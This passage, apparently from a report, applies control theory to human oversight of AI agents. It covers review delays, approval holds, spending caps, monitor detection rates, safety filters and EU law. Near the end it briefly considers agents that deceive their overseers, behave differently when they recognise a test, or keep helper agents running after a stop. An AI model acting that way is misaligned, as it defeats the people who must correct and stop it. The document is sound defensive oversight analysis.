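| | Simple filter | Smooth filter |
|---|---|---|
| Drivers | 29 | 29 |
| Share of the session with the filter acting | 19.7% | 30.3% |
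| Average change to the driver's inputs | 0.305 | 0.184 |

Drivers with the smooth filter had significantly fewer failures per minute than the 25 without any filter. They also felt more in control than those with the simple filter, and found the drive smoother and more satisfying. The difference in failures between the two filters was not statistically significant, so the experiment shows that abrupt overrides are unpleasant but not that they are more dangerous. The simulator had no physical motion, so abrupt overrides may disturb drivers more in a real car. Oh and colleagues warn that drivers could come to rely on the filter after long use, and suggest adding cues that coach them before an override becomes necessary.

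*Affective Shared Autonomy* (2026) addresses the same problem in a two-armed remote manipulator, where the operator feels a cue through the handle when the robot intervenes. *Dexterous In-Hand Object Pose Reaching with Learned Safety Filters* (2026) uses the smooth filter on a robot hand, also to avoid sudden interventions. There, the filter corrects a program instead of a person, as do the safety filters proposed for language models. *Boundary Sampling to Learn Predictive Safety Filters via Pontryagin's Maximum Principle* (2026) explains why a filter should let the margin shrink at all. A controller that never let V fall would interfere even when the machine was far from danger.

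### Choosing between the methods

| | Small gain | Passivity | Safety filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the designer must know about the person | The strongest possible response | The greatest shortage of passivity | Nothing, if the filter can replace every action |
| How cautious it is | Rules out accurate tracking | Allows high gain, but often adds drag | Depends on the worst case assumed for everyone else |
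| Authority it takes | None, but the machine responds weakly | None, but the person feels resistance | Partial or complete control near the boundary |
| Delay | Any fixed delay | Any fixed delay with wave variables | Only a delay included in the calculation |

When a person feels forces through a handle, passivity is usually the best starting point, with extra damping if the task requires them to hold a position or push back. Small gain is more useful when the person must add energy and the designer can keep the feedback weak. A safety filter suits a machine that the designer can model well and that has a clearly defined failure, such as leaving the road.

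Some machines need both passivity for stability and a filter for safety. The designer must then check the two together, because a filter that pushes back on the handle may add energy that was left out of the passivity calculation.

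## Applying these methods to the oversight of AI systems

A safety filter for a car can wait until the last moment to override the driver, because its designer has a model of the car and the override takes effect in a fraction of a second. A company that runs software agents usually can't calculate which actions will end in harm, and the person who could stop an agent may take hours to do so. But the company can measure that delay, work out what an agent could do in that time, and limit the damage.

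### Drawing the loop

Suppose a company's AI agents change its code, order supplies and write to customers. The controlled system consists of the agents and everything they can change. The sensors are the activity logs and the software that flags suspicious entries. Reviewers compare what they see with what the company wants. They act by stopping an agent, for example by pausing it or withdrawing its passwords.

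Safety engineers have a method for drawing such loops, System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA). It treats an accident as a loss of control instead of a broken part, so it can find hazards in systems where every component works as designed. The analyst works in four steps:

1. List the losses to prevent and the states of the system that could lead to them.
2. Draw who controls what, and what information comes back.
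3. Look for commands that would be dangerous if someone gave them, failed to give them, or gave them at the wrong time.
4. Work out how each of these could happen.

In the example, a loss might be customers acting on false information. The hazardous state is that an agent has wrong data and access to the mailing list, and the dangerous command is a pause that comes after the messages have been sent.

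*STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues, 2025) provides prompts that help analysts with the last step when the system contains AI. The prompts cover the controller's decision rule, its picture of the controlled system, the controlled system itself, the actuators, the sensors and the delays. The controller's picture is easy to overlook, but it can be wrong. For example, a reviewer may believe that an agent has stopped when the helper agents it started are still running.

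Barrett and colleagues demonstrate the prompts on one example, an intelligence agency that uses AI agents to monitor chats. This shows that analysts can follow the method, but not that it finds most hazards. They leave several kinds of system for later work, including systems with multiple AI agents and systems in which people and AI share control. The company in the example has both features.

For every kind of action, the finished drawing should name who can see it, who can stop it and who covers for them at night. A reviewer who can see a problem but has no authority to stop it adds delay. The range of possible responses matters too. Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026), in *Reframing AI Loss of Control*, argue that a controller needs enough variety in its responses to deal with whatever disturbs the system. If a reviewer's only option is to stop every agent at once, they may hesitate, because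 that would also halt a great deal of harmless work. They can decide more quickly to pause one agent or withdraw one permission.

### Measuring the delay

The relevant delay runs from an agent's first harmful action to its last, including the time before anyone notices and the time after someone orders a stop. The number of actions the agent takes in that time is its rate multiplied by the delay, so an agent that acts every ten seconds takes 720 actions in two hours. The table divides an illustrative two-hour delay into stages.

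| Stage | Time | Actions in that time |
|---|---|---|
| Monitoring software flags the problem | 15 min | 90 |
| The flag waits for a reviewer | 20 min | 120 |
| The reviewer investigates | 45 min | 270 |
| Someone with authority decides to stop the agent | 35 min | 210 |
| The stop takes effect | 5 min | 30 |
| Total | 120 min | 720 |

Most of the delay comes after a person has started to look, as in the OpenAI incident described earlier. A faster alarm could prevent at most 90 actions here.

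The company should plan for its long delays as well as its average one. If the same loop takes ten hours on a Saturday night, the agent takes 3,600 actions in that time. Several agents can also have the same fault, since they often run on the same model. Fifty agents with the same fault would take 36,000 actions in two hours.

### Reducing the number of actions

The next table compares four changes. Its last column assumes that 0.8 per cent of actions are irreversible, the share in Anthropic's sample of agents' actions. A malfunctioning agent might take irreversible actions more often.

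| Change | Actions before the agent stops | Irreversible actions that nobody approved |
|---|---|---|
| None | 720 | 5.8 |
| The agent acts once a minute | 120 | 1.0 |
| The reviewer may pause first and investigate later | 270 | 2.2 |
| A person approves every irreversible action | about 490 | 0 |
| An automatic monitor pauses the agent within 30 seconds in 89% of cases | 82 on average | 0.7 |

Slowing the agent helps in proportion to how much it is slowed, but it also makes harmless work take six times as long. A company might therefore slow the agent only on riskier tasks.

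Letting the reviewer pause the agent after a five-minute look cuts the delay to 45 minutes. This does little harm if a pause is easy to reverse.

Holding irreversible actions for approval only reduces the total number of actions from 720 to about 490, because the agent reaches such an action about every 21 minutes and waits perhaps ten minutes for a decision. The benefit is that irreversible actions no longer go through without review. How much this helps depends on the reviewers, and most of the testers in Anthropic's experiment approved a dangerous command.

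The automatic monitor is a fast loop underneath the slow human one. The average of 82 actions is misleading because it combines 3 actions when the monitor works with 720 when it does not. The 89 per cent figure is the share of seeded dangerous commands that Claude Code's classifier blocked, and a subtler fault might escape more often. The company therefore still needs to shorten the human delay. If the reviewer may also pause first, the average falls to 32 and the worst case to 270.

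False alarms limit how sensitive the monitor can be. If it wrongly pauses one action in 1,000, it will produce about 7 false pauses an hour across twenty agents. The reviewer in the earlier queueing example could clear only 6 an hour, so several agents would always be waiting.

### Hold points, silence and spending limits

Actions that become irreversible before the human loop can respond need approval in advance, so the measured delay also determines which actions to hold. With a two-hour delay, a price change needs approval because customers could act on it within minutes, but deleting a file that stays in a backup for 30 days does not. If the delay grows, the list of held actions should grow too.

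The company must also decide what happens when nobody responds. *Large Language Models in the Loop* (Du and Chan, 2026) surveys systems in which a language model supervises a fast controller. In the paper's scheme, the controller keeps its last settings if a call to the language model fails. This is sensible when the controller is stable by itself. A software agent's last setting, however, is permission to continue, so a faulty agent would carry on if nobody responded. Permission that expires is safer. If it lasts 30 minutes and only a person can renew it, the agent takes at most 180 more actions after the reviewers stop responding.

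Stopping an agent can itself do harm, for example if it is halfway through moving a database. For each kind of task, the company should define a safe point to stop, such as after finishing or reversing the current step.

A limit on the total damage is the only one of these protections that does not depend on the delay. If each purchase can cost up to £50 and every action could be a purchase, the agent could spend £36,000 in two hours. Without a cap, someone would have to stop the agent within 20 actions, or 200 seconds, to keep the loss to £1,000. If the payment system blocks spending beyond £1,000 until a person renews the budget, the limit holds however fast the agent works and whatever it is trying to do. Similar caps can apply to the number of messages sent or records changed.

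### Testing the loop

The company should then trigger the whole loop with a harmless fault, without warning the reviewers. It should time each drill until the last agent has taken its last action. Some drills should take place at night, and in some the assigned reviewer should deliberately not answer.

Even if 20 drills all finish within two hours, up to 14 per cent of real incidents could take longer, at 95 per cent confidence. Drills also measure only how fast people respond to an alarm. To measure how often the monitor and the reviewers detect a fault, the company needs seeded errors.

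### Corrections that repeat

A stop is a single correction, so it can't make a loop oscillate. Companies also adjust their agents' permissions repeatedly, and these corrections can overshoot as the bather's do. Suppose a company tightens permissions when monthly incidents exceed its target and relaxes them when incidents fall below it, based on two-month-old figures. If each adjustment removes a fraction K of the excess, the rule for the delayed shower applies. The number of incidents settles only if K is below 0.62, and it avoids overshooting only if K is at most 0.15. With up-to-date figures, the company could remove the whole excess in one adjustment.

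Eslami and Yu (2026), in *A Control-Theoretic Foundation for Agentic Systems*, consider an AI agent that changes a controller while it runs. The agent may adjust the controller's parameters, switch between strategies, rearrange its tools or revise its goals. They prove that all these changes, together with delay, use up a single stability budget. In the simplest version, the system is stable if

γ − Lρ − βτ − ln(ν)/T > 0.

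Here γ is the rate at which disturbances die out when the agent changes nothing, ρ is the speed of adaptation, τ is the total delay and T is the average time between switches. L, β and ν measure the damage that adaptation, delay and each switch can do, respectively.

In the stable example, the budget is 0.609 − 0.120 − 0.075 − 0.197 = 0.217. The delay could therefore rise from 0.03 to about 0.12 seconds, or the agent could switch every 1.9 seconds instead of every 4, but not both. In another example, the budget is −4.66 and the simulated system diverges.

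Eslami and Yu's theorem guarantees stability when the budget is positive but does not prove instability when it is negative, so they claim more than the theorem shows when they call the budget's sign a reliable early warning. These two examples are too far apart to test the boundary. A separate set of simulations tested it for switching alone, and instability began close to the predicted 1.30 seconds between switches. All the simulations used systems with only two state variables, and Eslami and Yu acknowledge that L and β may be hard to bound for a language model.

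Their remedy for rapid switching is easier to use. It sets one threshold for switching and another for switching back. For example, a company might impose strict permissions when a risk score rises above 0.7 and lift them only when it falls below 0.3. If the score can't change by more than 0.1 a minute, at least four minutes pass between switches.

### What EU law requires

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act will make some of this compulsory for high-risk systems. Under the current text, developers must design these systems so that people can oversee them while they are in use (European Commission, *Article 14*). This oversight is meant to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety and fundamental rights (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *Article 14*). According to INNOQ's plain-language summary, *Article 14*, overseers must be able to monitor, understand, intervene in and override the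 system. Organisations that use high-risk systems have a separate duty to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support (Mishcon de Reya, *Article 26 Obligations of Deployers of High-Risk AI Systems*).

These duties do not apply yet. The National Law Review reports that an amendment in force since 27 July 2026 postponed the rules for stand-alone high-risk systems from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. These systems include AI for employment, education, credit assessment, law enforcement and critical infrastructure. The rules for AI in products that EU safety law already covers, such as medical devices and machinery, will apply from 2 August 2028.

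These rules would generally cover an agent that ranks job applicants, but probably not one that only edits a company's own code. Neither article sets a maximum delay or a minimum detection rate, so a company has to choose its own figures and be ready to defend them.

### Safety filters for AI agents

The automatic loop in the example only pauses the agent. Some researchers want to replace a dangerous action with a safe one, as a safety filter does for a driver. *Human-AI Safety* (Bajcsy and Fisac, 2024) extends this idea to AI systems that interact with people. Its filter contains a fallback policy, designed only to avoid failure, and a monitor, which checks whether the fallback would still work after the AI's proposed action. If not, the filter substitutes another action.

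Bajcsy and Fisac prove that the filtered system never enters a state it classes as failure, given three conditions. The system must start in a state from which the fallback can keep it safe, the monitor's predictions must be right, and people must behave within the limits the designer assumed. The theorem covers only failures that the AI can detect. They mention a chatbot that makes a racist remark and can't detect that it has hurt the user.

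The theorem also assumes that the person is unpredictable and the AI tries to keep things safe. An overseer who doubts the agent needs a guarantee that holds whatever the agent does instead. The spending cap above is a simple example.

Pandya, Bland and colleagues (2025), in *From Refusal to Recovery*, trained a small language model as such a filter and tested it in three simulated settings.

- **Driving.** The filter steered a vehicle past obstacles using only text descriptions. It reached the goal safely in 77 per cent of runs and failed in 19 per cent. A version with access to the simulator's true state managed 85 and 13 per cent. GPT-5, with minimal reasoning and no special training, managed 40 and 59 per cent.
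- **Shopping.** The filter had to keep a shopping cart below $50 and succeeded from 7 of 8 starting points, the same as GPT-4o without special training.
- **Advice.** The filter advised a driver, whom another language model played. Failures fell from 55 to 25 per cent. With a driver who listened only to urgent-sounding advice, they fell from 68 to 57 per cent.

The driving result is the most informative because it shows that a filter can learn to recover from danger using text alone, but a 19 per cent failure rate is far from a guarantee. Eight shopping carts are too few to compare models. In the advice test, the filter's instructions included the correct steering action, so the test measured how well the filter could persuade the driver, not how well it could judge what was safe.

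Pandya and colleagues also tried a monitor that judged only whether the next action would cause a failure. Adding a recovery policy barely helped, because recovery was often impossible by the time the monitor raised an alarm. A company's monitor therefore needs to raise the alarm early enough for the rest of the oversight loop to act. Their method requires a realistic simulator and a fixed definition of failure, which few companies have for general office work.

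Other filters work inside the language model as it writes. *BarrierSteer* (2026) uses classifiers that read the model's internal activity to steer the model away from unsafe regions. It substantially reduced successful attacks on several families of models, but its guarantees hold only if the classifiers have learned the intended meaning of "unsafe". Singh, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Enforcing a Strict Safety Margin in LLM Text Generation*, keep the model a set distance from the boundary to leave room for errors. Their proof requires the model and the classifier to meet certain conditions, and they tested the method in simulations on a small model. Both methods control the text a model produces, but an agent can still do harm with text that looks innocent, such as an ordinary command run in the wrong folder.

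### Control at several levels

In *Controllable AI*, Amo Alonso and Pavone (2026) describe a generative model as a set of nested processes. The innermost ones combine words and pass the result through the model's layers. The next process out writes an answer step by step, and the outermost is the model's exchange with the world.

Engineers can measure and correct an AI system's inner processes directly. One method estimates a property, such as how negative the text is, from a weighted sum of a layer's activity. When the estimate leaves an allowed range, the method makes the smallest change to the activity that brings the estimate back. This made text from the language model Llama-3-8B less negative while keeping it natural. In a simulator, the method also slowed a robot without lowering its success rate.

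A human overseer works at the outermost level and can see what the agent does and give it instructions, but can't read or change its internal state. The inner processes have already finished by the time the overseer sees an action. Amo Alonso and Pavone conclude that intervention at this level should be "the last line of defense rather than the only one". They add that researchers have so far designed and tested the controllers one level at a time, although a correction at one level changes what the others have to control.

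Overseers can also test whether instructions can produce the behaviour they want. In one test, five rounds of feedback on how formal its writing was could reliably bring the language model Gemma3-4B to barely half of the range of formality. The method samples many conversations and records the results. With ten categories of result, 104 conversations are enough to find, with 95 per cent confidence, every category that turns up at least 5 per cent of the time. Rarer results may not appear, so the test can't prove that no instruction would produce them.

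*Out of Control* (Perrier, 2025) proposes a wider framework of ten stacked layers, from computer hardware to regulation. It helps a company consider where to correct a fault. For example, if reviewers keep rejecting the same mistake, the cause may be in the training data. Perrier illustrates the links between layers with a toy model in which a safety score is a known weighted sum of the language model's parameters, plus noise. Standard theory then gives the best controller. Nobody knows such a formula for a real language model, and Perrier reports no experiments.

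### Objections and replies

A control loop needs a number to compare with a target, and "acting as the company wants" is not a number. Liu and Xu (2025), in *Human-controllable AI*, note that even "meaningful human control", a phrase from the debate about autonomous weapons, has no universally accepted definition. Perrier discusses the related problem that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. This problem affects every method that optimises something. Robust control can allow for errors in the measure, but it doesn't tell a company what to measure.

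A better reply is to control a few quantities that have clear limits, such as spending, access to data and messages sent. Amo Alonso and Pavone point out that engineers learned to control jet engines this way without being able to describe them fully. This approach works for hazards the company can name, but an agent could stay within every limit and still give customers bad advice.

Another objection is that nobody has a measured model of an overseer who reads, thinks and then decides. The crossover model exists because trained people behave alike when they track a target. *A Model of Integrated Information Processing in Human-AI Interaction* (Schrills and Franke, 2026) describes people and AI systems as coupled control loops, but presents this model as a design heuristic that still needs testing. The delay calculation avoids the problem because it needs only people's response times, not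 a model of how they reason. Their detection rate is harder to determine and has to be measured by seeding errors and counting how many they catch.

AI systems also change with each release, so measurements of one version may not describe the next. Aircraft designers face the same problem and repeat their analysis after every change, but they make changes less often. A company can keep a new version on restricted permissions until it has passed the tests again. Approval holds and spending caps remain valid across versions if other software enforces them, but the delay calculation does not. If a new version acts every two seconds instead of every ten, a two-hour delay lets 3,600 actions pass instead of 720.

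The most serious objection is that an AI system may influence the person who oversees it or, unlike an aircraft, behave differently when it recognises a test. Drills still measure how fast the people and the stop command work, but tests of the agent's behaviour are weaker evidence if the agent can tell them from real work. If the agent also writes the reports that its reviewer reads, the loop's sensor is not independent of the system it measures.

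Perrier suggests using game theory to analyse deception. The analysis can assume the worst about the agent's intentions, but it still needs a correct list of what the agent can do. If the agent has broad permissions, the worst case may be so bad that the only useful conclusion is to narrow them. The possibility of deception therefore weakens any guarantee that depends on the agent's good behaviour, which adds to the reasons for independent logs and for limits that the agent can't change.

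### What carries over

Some theorems about feedback loops apply to AI oversight if their conditions hold, because their proofs do not depend on whether the controlled system is an aircraft or a software agent.

| Result | Condition |
|---|---|
| Actions that pass = rate × delay | The company has measured both, including at night |
| A review queue grows without limit if work arrives faster than reviewers can clear it | Reviewers do not cut their checks short to keep up |
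| A cap limits the total loss | Another system enforces the cap |
| Delay limits how strongly a company can correct an incident rate | Each correction has a roughly proportional and known effect |
| A safety filter prevents failure | Its predictions are right and it can recognise the failure |

The stability budget is also a theorem, but until someone can bound its constants for a language model, a company can use it only as a reminder that the destabilizing effects of faster adaptation, longer delays and more frequent switching add up. Du and Chan are similarly careful about their own stability argument, calling it "a design template, not a theorem".

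STPA and Perrier's layers can be used as checklists for AI oversight. Experience with aircraft that became unstable suddenly adds two checks, which are to test large corrections as well as small ones and to test every change of mode. For a software agent, a change of mode might be a new tool, wider permissions or the moment when an automatic monitor hands control back to a person. Completing these checklists can reveal hazards but does not show that the system is safe.

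The crossover model and the phase margin are only analogies here, because a reviewer who can only stop an agent or let it continue has no graded response to measure. Passivity is also hard to apply, because nobody has defined "energy" for an agent.
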